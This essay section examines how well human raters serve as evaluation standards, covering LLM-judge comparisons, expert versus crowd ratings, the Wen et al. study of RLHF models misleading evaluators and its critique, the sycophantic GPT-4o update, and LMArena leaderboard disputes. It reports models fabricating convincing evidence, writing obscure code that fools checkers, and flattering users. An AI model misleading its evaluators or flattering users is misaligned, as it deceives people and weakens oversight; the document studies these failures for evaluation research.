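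An uneven comparison can make a model judge look better than people. Researchers often compare the judge with the average of several raters, but compare each rater with only one other. In *JudgmentBench*, annotators agreed with the consensus of the others 66.2% of the time, 11 points more than they agreed with one another individually. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* describes a test in which judges seemed to beat people on this uneven comparison, but not when both were compared with the same standard. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo seemed to outperform people on code summaries that divided the raters, but a control using only human ratings showed the same advantage.

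### Experts and crowds

Raters can also agree with one another and still be a poor standard. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowd's average ratings were statistically reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the gap. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

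*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on all four criteria, while the experts' most common score changed with the criterion. On consistency, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the judge Gemma 3 reached 0.65. On fluency, the crowd and both judges tested did worse than chance. A team that validated Gemma 3 only against the crowd would probably have rejected it, even though it matched the experts well on consistency.

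Some ratings may not express an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no settled view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### Can RLHF mislead the raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this question, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (They are not the Wen and colleagues who studied reward-model accuracy.) They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which were which.

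For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers. They saw the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the model's argument for its choice. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts. Each task had 250 questions.

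The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one trained on ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they based the reward on only the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate the simple tests that people had written in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
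|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Still, guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so the readers were only a little better than chance even before training.

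The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with correctness, so the evaluators shared some mistakes.

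When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the evaluators were misled much less, so the flawed reward was at least partly responsible.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later found serious problems in the question-answering setup. It reports that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In the paper's own runs with the original setup, the policy learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

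They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that they withheld the story from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents, and that many companies also have to shorten their inputs. But the evaluators in their own study had the passage, and the original paper presented the setup as standard practice.

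The critique mainly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. The critics did not repeat the human study, so its evidence that people accepted more of these particular wrong answers still stands. They did not rerun the programming experiment either. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

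Other experiments have found that RLHF can raise approval while making responses less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In the paper's marketplace test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Even the critics of Wen and colleagues accept that training for approval can lead models to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products that learn from users' feedback.

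### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such a case. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

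Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured it.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results and a positive response from users against a few testers' impressions. It decided to launch because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong. It began the rollout on April 24 and started to withdraw the update four days later.

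A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the test partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to get. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

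OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative.

### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes by May 2025, according to LMArena (2025). Two disputes that spring showed how developers can raise a vote-based score without making their released model more accurate.

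In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its new Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard (Willison, *Llama 4*, 2025), which put it in second place. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*), but LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this one "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

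The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Adjusting for style moved it from second place to fifth, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap. Voters may also have liked its tone, or its answers may have been better in other ways. The ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many models had nearly equal scores.

The second dispute was over developers' ability to test many variants and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

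*The Leaderboard Illusion* submitted two identical copies of one model to LMArena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

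The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 or 20 variants. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

The identical copies' scores had standard errors of about 10 points. If 27 equally good variants had errors of that size, the formula for choosing the best checkpoint implies that the top scorer would look roughly 20 points better than it is. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of direct comparisons, but it can move a model past several close rivals.

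New votes remove this luck, but not a real difference in how much voters like each variant. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, which is true if "best" means the one visitors prefer, but the chosen variant isn't necessarily more accurate. LMArena announced that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

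Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that a model judge grades Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the trained model.

### Matching raters to questions

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that judged accuracy affected users' choices between answers more than any other feature. Most of the effect came at the bottom of the accuracy scale, so votes are more useful for identifying very inaccurate answers than for separating good answers from slightly better ones.

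On matters of taste, an evaluator wants to measure the rater's preference, but an average can hide large differences between people. In the same study, a user with average tastes preferred an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users preferred the answer without the table. A policy trained on the average would give those users a format they like less.

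On matters of fact, people do much better with more time. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Precise questions also help. In *MKA* (2026), raters with relevant expertise decided whether professional work met specific criteria, and agreed 99.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues' experts agreed less, which is unsurprising because they had to say which of two pieces of work was better overall, weighing accuracy against layout, style and relevance.

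| Rater | Questions the rater can answer | Questions that need other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors voting on a public leaderboard | Which model's answers do visitors prefer on the prompts they send? | Are the preferred answers correct? |
| Users clicking thumbs up or down | Did the answer please or annoy them at the time? | Did it serve them well later? |
| Evaluators with a few minutes | Does the answer contain an obvious error? | Is a polished, convincing answer correct? |
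| Experts with time, sources and tools | Is the answer correct, and does it meet professional standards? | Will the wider public like it? |
| Experienced testers using the model freely | Does it have a new fault that no existing test covers? | How common is the fault? |

Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons for each of 220 tasks. At an hour per comparison, that is about 2,000 hours of expert work per model. Their automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points below the experts' rate of agreement with one another, but the researchers still recommend expert comparison as the main method.
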